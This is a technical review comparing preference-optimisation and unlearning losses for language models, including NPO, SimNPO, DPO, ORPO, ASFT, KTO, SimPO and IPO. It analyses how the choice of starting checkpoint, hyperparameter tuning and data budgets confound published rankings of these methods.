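In machine unlearning, developers try to remove the influence of particular training data, such as private records or copyrighted text. The starting checkpoint has necessarily been trained on the material it is supposed to forget. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats this material as rejected responses with no chosen counterpart. With R(y) as the log-probability of y under the trained model minus that under the reference, its loss for one passage is:

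L_NPO = −(2/β) · log σ(−β · R(y))

The reference is a frozen copy of the model before unlearning. The gradient lowers the passage's log-probability with a weight of 2σ(β · R(y)). This weight starts at 1 and falls towards zero as the passage becomes less likely than under the reference, which keeps the method from degrading the model without limit.

"Simplicity Prevails", which introduces SimNPO, a variant of NPO without a reference model, argues that NPO suffers from "reference model bias". NPO weights each passage by how far it has moved from the reference, rather than by how well the model still remembers it. Consider two invented passages of 100 tokens. The model has memorised one, with an average log-probability of −0.1 per token, and barely knows the other, at −3. NPO gives both a weight of 1 at first. After each passage's total log-probability has fallen by 30, both have a weight of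 about 0.09 at β = 0.1. NPO has then almost stopped unlearning the memorised passage, although its average log-probability is only down to −0.4 per token, which means the model still gives each token a typical probability of about 67%.

SimNPO replaces R(y) with the average log-probability per token, a(y):

L_SimNPO = −(2/β) · log σ(−β · a(y) − γ)

With β = 2.5 and γ = 0, and omitting the 1/100 length factor that both passages share, the initial weights are 0.88 for the memorised passage and 0.001 for the other. When the memorised passage's log-probability reaches −0.4 per token, its weight is still 0.54, so SimNPO concentrates on memorised text.

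In NPO, the reference affects how quickly the model forgets each passage but doesn't set a final level, because the loss keeps falling as the passage becomes less likely. In DPO, by contrast, the reference helps set a finite optimal margin when judges disagree. Developers can also start NPO and SimNPO from the same checkpoint, since the task supplies the model to be unlearned. A difference between them would then be due to the method, though its size could still depend on how thoroughly that model had memorised the data.

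## How can methods with their own fine-tuning stage be compared with the rest?

Researchers can compare the preference terms alone, all starting from one SFT checkpoint, or compare whole recipes with the same data or compute budget. In the most direct test of ORPO, it trailed DPO by 8.6 points when each followed its usual recipe, and led by 0.7 points when its preference term followed a separate SFT stage. The better starting point alone does not explain this change, because ORPO's built-in SFT term was also removed, and starting from an SFT checkpoint did not help while that term was still there.

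No single starting checkpoint allows every method to be trained as designed. ORPO starts from a base model because its loss already includes SFT, as does the loss of ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning), another one-stage method. If DPO also starts from the base model, it misses the SFT stage it normally relies on. If all three start from an SFT checkpoint, ORPO and ASFT repeat the fine-tuning. Methods that use control tokens need an SFT stage that teaches the model those tokens, which the other methods don't use.

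### Moving ORPO and ASFT behind an SFT stage

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, split each one-stage loss into its SFT term and its preference term, which has a weight of λ. ORPO's preference term compares the two responses, while ASFT's scores each one separately. With p(y) = exp(a(y)), the typical probability per token, ASFT's preference term is:

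−log p(y_w) − log(1 − p(y_l))

They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback in every run. The SFT stage used only the chosen responses from the same pairs, so the two-stage recipes had no extra data. For the one-stage recipes, they tried three learning rates, four values of λ, and one or two epochs. The two-stage recipes had one epoch of SFT and one of preference training, again with three learning rates. The table shows the tuned results, with standard errors in brackets.

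| Start | Loss | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SFT only | 6.7 (0.43) | 4.5 (0.63) |
| Base | ORPO with SFT term | 14.8 (0.71) | 10.3 (0.95) |
| Base | ASFT with SFT term | 14.5 (0.73) | 10.2 (0.94) |
| SFT | ORPO with SFT term | 13.4 (0.69) | 9.3 (0.91) |
| SFT | ASFT with SFT term | 11.4 (0.63) | 7.5 (0.83) |
| SFT | ORPO, preference term only | 24.1 (0.84) | 17.8 (1.17) |
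| SFT | ASFT, preference term only | 16.4 (0.72) | 11.9 (0.99) |
| SFT | DPO | 23.4 (0.85) | 20.0 (1.18) |

ORPO's 0.7-point lead over DPO is smaller than the standard error of the difference, about 1.2 points. DPO leads by 2.2 points on both the raw win rate and ArenaHard, a second test with a model as judge. The two methods are therefore close after SFT, and the results don't show that ORPO is better.

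A separate SFT stage also widens the gap between ORPO and ASFT. As one-stage methods they score 14.8 and 14.5, but after a separate SFT stage ORPO's preference term leads by 7.7 points. Someone who compared only the published recipes would conclude that the choice between the two losses makes no difference.

### Was it the starting checkpoint?

The improvement from 14.8 to 24.1 combines the effect of starting from the SFT checkpoint instead of the base model with the effect of removing the SFT term from the loss.

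| ORPO | From the base model | From the SFT checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| With SFT term | 14.8 | 13.4 |
| Preference term only | Not reported | 24.1 |

Changing only the starting model, from the base model to the SFT checkpoint, lowers the score by 1.4 points, which could be chance. Removing the SFT term from the loss then adds 10.7 points. In this order, the change of starting model explains none of the gain. Calculating its effect in the opposite order requires the score from training the base model with the preference term alone, and that run is missing. If that score were 22, switching to the SFT checkpoint would add only 2.1 points; if it were 5, the switch would add 19.1.

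Another experiment in the study suggests that the missing score is low. Gorbatovski and colleagues also applied each preference term directly to the base model, with a different SFT dataset for comparison, and found that even a little SFT gave substantial gains. They used settings tuned for starting from a fully fine-tuned model, which may have put the base model at a disadvantage. Still, the most likely explanation is that the model needs some SFT, which the SFT term provides when training starts from the base model, and that the term repeats earlier work and interferes with preference training when training starts from the SFT checkpoint.

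ORPO's SFT term could interfere with preference learning when training starts from an SFT checkpoint. Suppose a model gives the chosen response a typical probability of 0.45 per token and the rejected one 0.40. With λ = 1, which worked best in the one-stage runs, the preference term pushes up the chosen response's average log-probability with a gradient of 0.82, and the SFT term does so with a gradient of 1. When the probabilities reach 0.60 and 0.20, the preference term's gradient has dropped to 0.36, but the SFT term's is still 1. Nearly three-quarters of the upward push on the chosen response then comes from imitating responses that the SFT checkpoint has already been trained on once.

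ASFT's preference term already contains the imitation loss −log p(y_w), so at λ = 1 removing the SFT term only halves the weight on imitation. That may be why ASFT gained less from the removal than ORPO did (5.0 points versus 10.7).

The learning rates also differ. ORPO's best rate was 10⁻⁵ from the base model. From the SFT checkpoint, it was 10⁻⁶ with the SFT term and 5 × 10⁻⁷ without it. Both runs with the SFT term did best at the highest rate tried for them, and nobody tried rates between 10⁻⁶ and 6 × 10⁻⁶. With better tuning, ORPO with its SFT term might therefore score above 13.4 from the SFT checkpoint. That run also trained on the preference pairs for only one epoch, whereas the one-stage runs did best with two. The standard errors don't include the effects of these choices or the variation between training runs.

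### Giving every method the same tuning parameter

DPO has another advantage in many comparisons, which is that developers can tune β. ORPO and ASFT have no equivalent, since λ only sets how much the preference term counts relative to SFT. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one by multiplying each log-odds by β, so that ORPO's preference term becomes:

−log σ(β · (log odds(y_w) − log odds(y_l)))

They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on UltraChat, a larger set of about 208,000 conversations, and started every method from that checkpoint. Tuning β instead of leaving it at 1 raised the length-controlled win rate by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT, so using the same checkpoint without tuning β would have left ASFT well below its best.

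From matched starting points and with β tuned for every method, the four methods that compare the two responses directly (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) scored between 19.0 and 21.5 on ArenaHard. Four methods that score responses separately, including ASFT, scored between 13.5 and 17.3. Eight methods can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so if the grouping is irrelevant, a complete separation like this has a probability of 1 in 70. The separation was less clear with a smaller 3B model. ORPO and ASFT both have their own SFT stage, but ORPO is in the stronger group and ASFT is in the weaker one, so having that stage doesn't predict a method's group.

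### How much fine-tuning does the common start need?

A common SFT checkpoint could favour some methods over others if the methods need different amounts of fine-tuning. To test this, Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned seven checkpoints on 1%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of UltraChat, and ran each preference method from all seven. The methods levelled off at around 10% of the data (still about 21,000 conversations), where they reached at least 95% of their full-data score. Above this level, the exact amount of SFT should matter little to the comparison.

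At 1–5%, DPO and IPO did better than the other methods. Both use a reference model, which might protect them when the starting model is weak. At 3%, ASFT overtook ORPO, SimPO and all the other methods that score responses separately.

There is a simpler explanation for this order. The researchers kept the settings that had worked best with the full dataset, so each method had its own learning rate:

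| Method | Learning rate (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|
| DPO, IPO | 10 |
| ASFT | 7 |
| SimPO | 6 |
| ORPO | 5 |
| The other three methods that score responses separately | 3 |

The methods with higher learning rates did better at 3%. A poorly fine-tuned model has more left to learn, and a higher rate lets it learn more in one epoch. The optimiser, Adam, rescales gradients, so the rates are roughly comparable across losses. Retuning each method at 3% would show whether DPO and IPO work better from a poorly fine-tuned model or did better only because their learning rates were higher.

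### Can preference training skip SFT?

KTO complicates the choice of a common starting point because it worked without SFT on Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters. Ethayarajh and colleagues found this for no other method they tested, and suggest that KTO's steady response length may explain it. KTO was competitive with DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters when both followed SFT. A matched comparison therefore favours KTO when both methods start from the base model, but shows little difference when they start from an SFT checkpoint. Both comparisons are fair, but the second is more relevant to a developer who plans to do SFT anyway.

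KTO still benefits from SFT on some tasks. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 examples, using 0, 100 or 1,000 for SFT and the rest for DPO or KTO. On grade-school maths problems, both methods did much better with even a small share of SFT. Instruction following improved more gradually. The model was smaller than those that had performed well without SFT, so either its size or the task could explain the difference.

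The researchers read 50 maths answers from each kind of model to see what had gone wrong. The base model often replied with a single word or phrase, even when the instructions asked for step-by-step working. Models preference-trained directly from the base model showed some working but did not follow the requested format. Training first on 1,000 SFT examples largely fixed this.

They blame the reference model, since DPO penalises moving away from the base model's habit of giving short answers. If so, a lower β should help, but it helped only slightly, so the initial weights are probably part of the problem too. A model that rarely writes out its working has to learn to do so from scratch, even if the loss ties it only loosely to the reference model.

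### Methods that need control tokens

Controllable preference optimisation requires a special SFT stage, much as adversarial DPO requires its toxic start. Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on prompts with tokens that state the desired level of helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. They then applied a version of DPO with the same tokens in the prompt. (They abbreviate the method to CPO, but it is unrelated to the CPO of Yang and colleagues.)

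In the second stage, the token can change which response counts as better. Suppose one response scores 5 for helpfulness and 3 for honesty, and another scores 2 and 5. Without a token, the first has the higher total, 8 versus 7. If the token specifies a helpfulness of 2, the method replaces each helpfulness score with a penalty of half its distance from 2. The first response then gets −1.5 + 3 = 1.5 and the second gets 0 + 5 = 5, so the second becomes the chosen response.

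Guo and colleagues say that the baselines in their main comparison use the same base model and alignment data, but they don't specify whether DPO started from the ordinary SFT checkpoint or the control-token one. An appendix experiment labels its DPO run as following control-token SFT. Scores are out of 10, and the models with control tokens were asked for the highest level of the quality being tested.

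| Experiment | Training | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Ordinary SFT | 6.53 | 8.20 | 2.58 |
| Main | DPO, start not specified | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 |
| Main | Control-token SFT | 6.43 | 8.50 | 5.18 |
| Main | Controllable method | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 |
| Appendix | Ordinary SFT | 6.53 | 8.18 | 2.60 |
| Appendix | Control-token SFT | 6.63 | 8.54 | 6.30 |
| Appendix | Control-token SFT, then DPO | 6.83 | 8.78 | 7.20 |
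| Appendix | Controllable method | 6.92 | 8.80 | 7.64 |

In the main comparison, the controllable method beats DPO by 1.12, 0.64 and 2.16 points. When DPO starts from the control-token checkpoint, those leads shrink to 0.09, 0.02 and 0.44. In the appendix, harmlessness scores rise by 5.04 points from ordinary SFT to the full method, and control-token SFT accounts for 3.70 of those points.

The starting model may not explain all of the shrinkage. The appendix experiment trains for one quality at a time, which removes the conflict between qualities that the method is meant to ease, so DPO should do relatively better there whatever the starting model.

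The second stage has a much clearer effect on control. When the token is set to the lowest level of harmlessness, DPO from the control-token checkpoint still scores 7.50, so it has learned to ignore the token. The controllable method scores 1.56. For helpfulness, the figures are 6.46 and 1.29. When both methods start from the same checkpoint, the new loss preserves the user's control but adds little to the best scores.

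The token also gives the model information at test time. In the main comparison, the controllable method averages 7.69 by using the helpfulness token on the helpfulness test, the honesty token on the honesty test, and so on. With one token throughout, it averages 6.26, 6.71 or 5.92, depending on the token. DPO averages 6.38, and Curry-DPO, a variant that trains on the qualities in turn, averages 6.71. A user who knows what each prompt requires can get the 7.69, but no single token beats Curry-DPO.

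### Matching data and computing power

Whole recipes can be compared without a common starting point if they have the same budget. Raghavendra and colleagues fixed the total number of training examples, from 100 to 20,000, and varied the share used for SFT. Below 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With larger budgets, it was usually best to do some SFT first and use most of the data for preference training.

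How the data budget is split between SFT and DPO can matter more than its size. On summarisation, helpfulness and maths, 5,000 examples with 25% for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with 75% for SFT. A one-stage method could therefore look up to four times as data-efficient as SFT followed by DPO just because the researchers chose a bad split for DPO. A fair comparison on a fixed budget requires tuning the split as well as β.

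Methods trained on the same number of examples can differ in cost. When Raghavendra and colleagues generated maths data with GPT-4o, an SFT example cost $0.0023 and a preference annotation $0.0011, so $11 would buy about 4,800 SFT examples or 10,000 preference annotations. At such prices, a budget set in dollars favours preference training more than one set in examples does. They also simulated price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5 and found that SFT was worth a large share of the budget only when the budget was small or SFT examples were much cheaper.

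A very small study had different results. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to judge whether two questions have the same meaning. Accuracy was 89.87% with SFT alone, 89.46% with DPO alone, and 90.05% with SFT followed by DPO. They ran each recipe once, and the two-stage model reached its best result after 14 epochs in total, compared with 9 for SFT alone.

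The close scores are weak evidence about whether DPO needs SFT in general. Feng and Yang's DPO loss, as printed, has no reference model, and the task has only two possible answers. If z is the log-odds of the correct answer, the SFT loss is −log σ(z) and the DPO loss is −log σ(βz), with β = 0.2. The two losses differ only in how z is scaled, so it isn't surprising that either works when training starts from the pretrained model.

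Their other task, continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, includes a more useful comparison because it divides a fixed set of 131 poems. SFT on all the poems scored about 41.8 for overlap with the original text, SFT on half and DPO on the other half scored 41.7, and SFT on half alone scored about 41.5. With so few poems, using half the data for preference training made no noticeable difference.

Compute is a third possible budget, and it can differ widely even when the number of examples is the same. Suppose training on a response takes one unit of compute, and running it through a frozen reference model takes a third of a unit because there is no backward pass. An SFT example then takes 1 unit, and a DPO pair takes about 2.7 because both responses go through both models. One epoch on 10,000 examples takes 10,000 units if all of them are used for SFT, and about 22,500 if 25% are used for SFT and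 the rest for DPO.

A lack of computation can't explain one-stage ORPO's low score in the Gorbatovski study. By the same count, two epochs of one-stage ORPO take 4 units of computation per pair. One epoch of SFT followed by one of ORPO's preference term takes 3, and SFT followed by DPO takes about 3.7. The one-stage recipe used the same data and at least as much computation as the others, but scored about 9 points lower.

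## Does the ranking of methods hold across starting models?

Only part of the ranking holds. Meng and colleagues applied DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO to four starting models, and SimPO came first and DPO second on all four. The other three methods finished in one order on the Mistral models and in roughly the reverse order on the Llama 3 models. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports a larger change, in which SimPO goes from worst to best as the starting model grows, but that result depends on how the test scores answers.

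### Five methods from four starting models

Meng and colleagues used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in two set-ups each. In the Base set-ups, they fine-tuned the pretrained model on UltraChat themselves and then ran preference training on UltraFeedback. In the Instruct set-ups, they started from the instruction-tuned model the developers had released. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

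| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |

Starting from the Mistral models, ORPO beats IPO by 2.9 points (Base) and 4.2 points (Instruct). Starting from the Llama models, it loses by 2.2 and 7.1 points. The gap between the methods therefore changes by 5.1 points in the Base set-ups and 11.3 in the Instruct ones, or about 2.6 and 4.3 standard errors. This is unlikely to be due to chance, even though this pair was picked out after comparing all ten possible pairs. The raw win rates show the same reversal. On ArenaHard the reversal is less complete, because IPO also leads by half a point from Mistral-Base.

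The two Base set-ups share their SFT data and preference pairs, so the reversal between them must come from the pretrained model or from the settings, which Meng and colleagues retuned for each starting model. The Instruct set-ups use different preference data. The released model wrote five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a ranking model called PairRM picked the best and the worst. Moving from Mistral-Base to Mistral-Instruct therefore changes the initial weights, the reference model, the responses and the labeller. Yet the order of the five methods barely changes within a model family. In these results the ranking varies more with the pretrained model than with the fine-tuning, though two families are too few to establish a rule.

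ORPO ranked low when trained from Llama 3, but its preference term might not rank low on its own. Meng and colleagues started ORPO from the same SFT checkpoints as the other methods but kept the SFT term in its loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that this combination held ORPO back.

SimPO's lead over DPO is steadier, at 3.8 to 6.4 points. SimPO's search ranges allow 48 combinations of learning rate, β and γ, while DPO's allow 12 combinations of learning rate and β. If every combination were equally good and scores varied only by sampling error of about a point, picking the best of 48 instead of the best of 12 would add roughly 0.6 points. Luck in the search therefore explains little of the lead, but a finer search could also have found settings that really suit SimPO better.

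Other teams' results are mixed. Yuan and colleagues also found that SimPO performed much better than DPO when training started from a Llama 3 8B SFT checkpoint, but Gorbatovski and colleagues, who tuned β for every method, found that the two scored similarly on ArenaHard.

### The same start with different data

Changing the preference labels can reorder the methods even when the starting model stays the same. Meng and colleagues repeated the Llama-3-Instruct experiment using a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, to choose the best and worst responses.

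| Method | PairRM labels | ArmoRM labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 44.7 | 53.7 | +9.0 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 48.2 | +7.9 |
| IPO | 35.6 | 46.8 | +11.2 |
| KTO | 33.1 | 34.1 | +1.0 |
| ORPO | 28.5 | 38.1 | +9.6 |

ORPO goes from 4.6 points behind KTO to 4.0 points ahead. With the new labels, the gap in length-controlled win rate between the best and worst of the five methods widens from 16.2 to 19.6 points, even though Meng and colleagues conclude that differences between methods shrink when the starting model is strong and the data is good. DPO and SimPO do tie on raw win rate with the new labels, which fits that conclusion.

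Meng and colleagues also tested SimPO's length normalisation on its own, by dividing each log-ratio in the DPO loss by the length of the response. This raised DPO's score from 15.1 to 21.0 when training started from Mistral-Base, but lowered it from 26.8 to 21.7 from Mistral-Instruct. They attribute the difference to the preference data. The pairs in the Mistral-Base set-up have a strong length bias, whereas chosen and rejected responses in the Mistral-Instruct set-up have similar lengths. If they are right, the apparent interaction between method and starting model is really between method and preference data. From Mistral-Base, the modified DPO also scores within half a point of SimPO, so most of SimPO's lead over DPO there probably comes from averaging over tokens and not from dropping the reference model.

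### Three starts with the same preference data

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B on the same preference data, UltraFeedback, from three starting points: after SFT on UltraChat, directly from the pretrained model, and from Mistral-Instruct. Besides DPO, IPO and KTO, they tested contrastive preference optimisation, a reference-free method with an SFT term in its loss. It is also abbreviated CPO but is unrelated to the two CPO methods above. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 grade-school maths problems.

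| Method | After SFT | From the pretrained model | From Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on UltraChat only | 26.8 | 26.8 | 37.7 |
| DPO | 30.6 | 36.0 | 33.6 |
| IPO | 31.3 | 19.9 | 38.1 |
| KTO | 34.7 | 42.2 | 38.3 |
| Contrastive preference optimisation | 27.9 | 34.2 | 38.5 |

IPO ranks second when training starts from the SFT model and last, by 14 points, when it starts from the pretrained model. From Mistral-Instruct it is practically level with the leaders, since differences of less than about 3.5 points could easily be chance. KTO is first or close to first from every start. Saeidi and colleagues say that KTO consistently outperforms the other methods in all three scenarios, but their results from Mistral-Instruct don't support this. DPO leads there on truthfulness, and IPO leads on MT-Bench, a small chat test, though by too little to mean much.

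They used the same learning rate and β = 0.1 for every method and starting model. IPO may therefore have collapsed from the pretrained model because these settings suited the other two starting models but not this one. Liu, Liu and Cohan found a similar problem when they moved DPO's β from one model to another.

The truthfulness results show that a starting model's abilities can easily be mistaken for a method's effect. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, KTO scored 45.9 after SFT and 67.0 when it started from Mistral-Instruct. With the same starting model, the four methods never differed by more than 4.6 points. Saeidi and colleagues note that KTO from Mistral-Instruct beat the SFT model by 17.5 points, and conclude that preference training improves truthfulness much more when it starts from an instruction-tuned model. However, Meng and colleagues measured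 Mistral-Instruct itself at 66.8 on the same test, so KTO had hardly changed the score. The SFT model that KTO beat was apparently Mistral-Instruct after further training on UltraChat, which would have removed most of the advantage that KTO preserved.

The two teams' maths results give a rough check on whether rankings repeat from the same starting model. Starting from Mistral after SFT on UltraChat, both teams found that KTO beat IPO, and IPO beat DPO. But KTO's lead over DPO was 4.1 points for Saeidi and colleagues and 16.8 for Meng and colleagues, whose DPO model scored 21.8%, well below its starting checkpoint. Starting from Mistral-Instruct, one team found DPO last of the four methods and the other found it first, though that lead was within sampling error. The teams trained Mistral-Instruct with different preference pairs and settings, so sharing a checkpoint was not enough to reproduce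 the ranking.

The choice of test can affect the ranking of methods more than the choice of starting model. With all four of Meng and colleagues' starting models, SimPO had the highest length-controlled win rate but ranked fourth or fifth of the five methods on GSM8K. ORPO ranked first on GSM8K with three of them.

KTO's advantage in maths also has a counterexample. Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) report in *PORT* that DPO improved mathematical reasoning more than KTO or ORPO, with Falcon2-11B as their main model. They first fine-tuned it on worked GSM8K solutions, then built preference pairs by randomly replacing digits in correct steps to make wrong ones. These pairs differ in only a few tokens, unlike the general chat responses in UltraFeedback, so either the data or the starting model could explain why DPO did better.

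### SimPO's reversal between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters

Li ran about 240 training runs in one codebase, including a comparison of eight training algorithms at up to four sizes. Every run started from a Qwen 2.5 Instruct model, and the preference pairs came from models' own attempts at GSM8K's training problems. The main test was GSM8K with strict matching, which accepts an answer only in the expected format, while flexible matching also accepts other formats. The table leaves out the online reinforcement-learning methods and the smallest model.

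| Training | 1.5B, strict | 3B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

With strict matching, SimPO is last at 1.5B and first at 7B. SFT makes the opposite journey. Li attributes the reversal to scale.

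With flexible matching, SimPO ranks fourth of five at 7B and trails DPO by 4.0 points, about 2.8 standard errors. With strict matching, it leads DPO by only 2.0 points, or 1.4 standard errors, so the claim that SimPO is best at 7B rests on the weaker of the two differences. Li infers that SimPO's answers are exceptionally well formatted from its strict score, which is 4.9 points above its flexible one. But a model that gave every answer in the right format should score about the same on both. SimPO's gap means that at least 4.9% of its responses contained the right answer in the right format and still failed the flexible test, possibly because the model kept writing after the answer and the flexible rule picked up a later number.

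Formatting distorts the 3B results even more. The 3B starting model scores 10.7% with strict matching and 62.9% with flexible matching. After training, the flexible score is 44.3% for SFT, 42.9% for DPO and 40.6% for SimPO. SFT and DPO look like improvements under strict matching but seriously damaging under flexible matching. Li attributes DPO's rise of 67.9 points between 3B and 7B to scale, but the starting models already differ by 65.1 points, largely because the 3B model doesn't use the expected format. Each size of Qwen is a different starting checkpoint with its own behaviour, so a comparison across sizes can't separate the effect of scale from those differences in behaviour.

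SimPO's strict and flexible scores are almost the same at 1.5B, so formatting doesn't explain its poor score there. Its settings might, because Li used β = 0.1 for every preference method, while Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO. The table compares SimPO's required lead and gradient weights under Li's settings and under those Meng and colleagues used for Llama-3-Base.

| | β = 2.0, γ = 1.0 | β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 |
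|---|---|---|
| Required lead per token, γ/β | 0.5 | 5 |
| The same lead as a ratio of probabilities | 1.6 | 148 |
| Weight when the two responses are level | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Weight when the chosen response leads by 1 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

At Li's settings, the chosen response's typical token would have to be 148 times as likely as the rejected one's. Since no probability can exceed 100%, the rejected response's typical token would have to have a probability below 0.7%. The loss keeps pushing almost equally hard on every pair, including those the model already ranks correctly, and this could easily harm a small model. Li says the variants ran at their published default settings, but SimPO did not.

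Training also differed between 3B and 7B. The main runs up to 3B updated all the weights, while the 7B runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. To rule out LoRA as the cause, Li also ran it at 3B and found almost no difference. But the LoRA results match those of the original full runs to two decimal places for both SFT (18.04%) and SimPO (6.90%), so it is worth checking whether the two set-ups really differed. Training SimPO also took about 330 minutes at 7B and 12 at 3B, a far bigger gap than the difference in size would suggest. The 7B runs may have had more training steps or longer responses.

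SimPO trailed DPO by about 10 points at 1.5B, but at 7B it was somewhere between 4 points behind and 2 ahead. Scale could explain the change, but so could LoRA, the length of training or the starting models. Li, the sole author of the preprint, has released the code and raw outputs, so other researchers could test these explanations. They could start with a run at 1.5B using SimPO's recommended β, which would take little compute.

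### Twenty variants of DPO

Li also compared DPO with 19 other preference losses from the 1.5B checkpoint, with five runs of each. At a significance threshold of 0.05/19, or 0.0026, to correct for the 19 comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Li concludes that the choice of loss function changes results by only about one point and that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO.

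The experiment is too small to support the first conclusion. DPO averaged 49.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points across runs. With five runs each, a variant would need a true advantage of more than 5 points to have an 80% chance of passing the strict corrected threshold. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO (p = 0.013), with a 95% interval before the correction of about 1.3 to 6.9 points. Its failure to pass the corrected test is not evidence that it equals DPO. Even without SimPO and the next-worst variant, the averages range from 45.8% to 53.9%.

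ORPO's high score may also be due more to the task than to its preference term, since SFT alone beat DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO at 1.5B, and ORPO's loss includes SFT. After the main runs, Li discovered a fault in how the code handled random seeds, which makes the variation between runs harder to interpret.

The differences nearly disappear on another test. Li tested five of the 1.5B models on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder problems, and their scores ranged only from 26.5% to 27.0%. The standard error of each score is about 0.6 points, so SimPO's second place there is within the noise. A ranking of models trained and tested on GSM8K may not hold even for other maths problems.

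### What carries over to a new starting model

DPO's advantage over KTO on chat tests has the best support. Meng and colleagues found it from all four starting models, and *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports a similar pattern from Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with many variants, including KTO and contrastive preference optimisation, failing to beat DPO. This is a partial replication, because the study mainly tested a new method and used a less powerful judge. The advantage seems limited to chat, because KTO scored better on maths when training started from Mistral after SFT.

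The starting model can change some effects of a single method but not others. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) ran DPO both from unchanged checkpoints and from checkpoints fine-tuned on human-written responses. For every model and dataset, DPO widened the preference margin and made held-out human responses less likely than before DPO training. But its effect on how far the model's generated responses were from human ones differed between the two starts, which likelihoods alone would not show.

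Side effects can also depend on the starting model. Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it with SimPO at the same learning rate, 10⁻⁶, using pairs of responses that each model had written and ArmoRM had ranked. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama gained 27.7 points and Gemma 19.9. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K without worked examples in the prompt fell from 78.5% to 57.4%, while Gemma's stayed at 87.4%. Halving Llama's learning rate kept its accuracy at 77.0% but reduced its AlpacaEval 2 gain by 9 points.

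Hyperparameters transfer poorly between starting models, even for SimPO, which led every time. Its best γ ranged from 0.3 to 1.6 across the four original starting models, and Meng and colleagues raised β from 2.5 to 10 for the relabelled Llama-3-Instruct data. Comparing methods from a new checkpoint therefore requires tuning each of them, including the baseline, on that checkpoint.

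## Which controlled experiments separate the method from its starting model?

Researchers can separate the effect of the method from that of the starting model by training every method from every starting checkpoint on the same preference data, tuning each combination separately. This takes a lot of compute, and controls that take less remove some confounds but leave others. For adversarial DPO, a thorough experiment would need 14 combinations, but four of them would answer the main question.

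### Matched starts and crossed designs

Starting every method from the same checkpoint removes the confounding, but it measures the effect of the method only at that checkpoint, which may suit one method better. For example, Kim and Lee started their methods from the toxic checkpoint, which they had built for adversarial DPO.

A crossed design runs every method from every starting checkpoint. With two methods and two checkpoints, the four scores show the effect of the method at each checkpoint, the effect of the checkpoint under each method, and the interaction between method and checkpoint. However, swapping a whole checkpoint doesn't show whether a difference comes from its initial weights, its log-probability margins as the reference model, or the preference pairs built from its outputs.

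Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated their eight-method comparison on Mistral 7B. As with Llama 3.1 8B, the four methods that compare the two responses directly did better than the other four. The order within that group changed, with ORPO best overall from Llama and IPO best on length-controlled win rate from Mistral. A matched comparison on only one of these models could not have shown that the best method might change with the starting model.

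### Swapping the weights and the reference separately

DPO needs only stored log-probabilities from its reference model, so researchers can take the initial weights from one checkpoint and the reference from another. A toxic and a clean checkpoint give four combinations. One combination starts DPO from the toxic weights and uses the clean reference. If the resulting model is still less evasive than one that uses the clean checkpoint for both, the benefit comes from the initial weights. If it is equally evasive, the benefit comes from the toxic reference.

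Liu, Liu and Cohan ran part of this design when they swapped the reference model and kept the starting weights fixed. Their best β rose as much as a hundredfold after a swap, so swapping the reference without retuning β could look harmful only because β is wrong. Reference-free methods such as SimPO offer a partial check without a swap because, if the preference data is fixed, the starting checkpoint can affect these methods only through its weights.

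### Who writes the preference pairs?

A fixed set of preference pairs keeps the training data the same for every checkpoint, but it may favour the checkpoint that wrote it.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained models from one SFT checkpoint with the IPO loss, varying only the source of the preference pairs. When a much stronger model wrote both responses, training improved only slightly on the SFT checkpoint. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT checkpoint generally worked better, even though the responses were worse.

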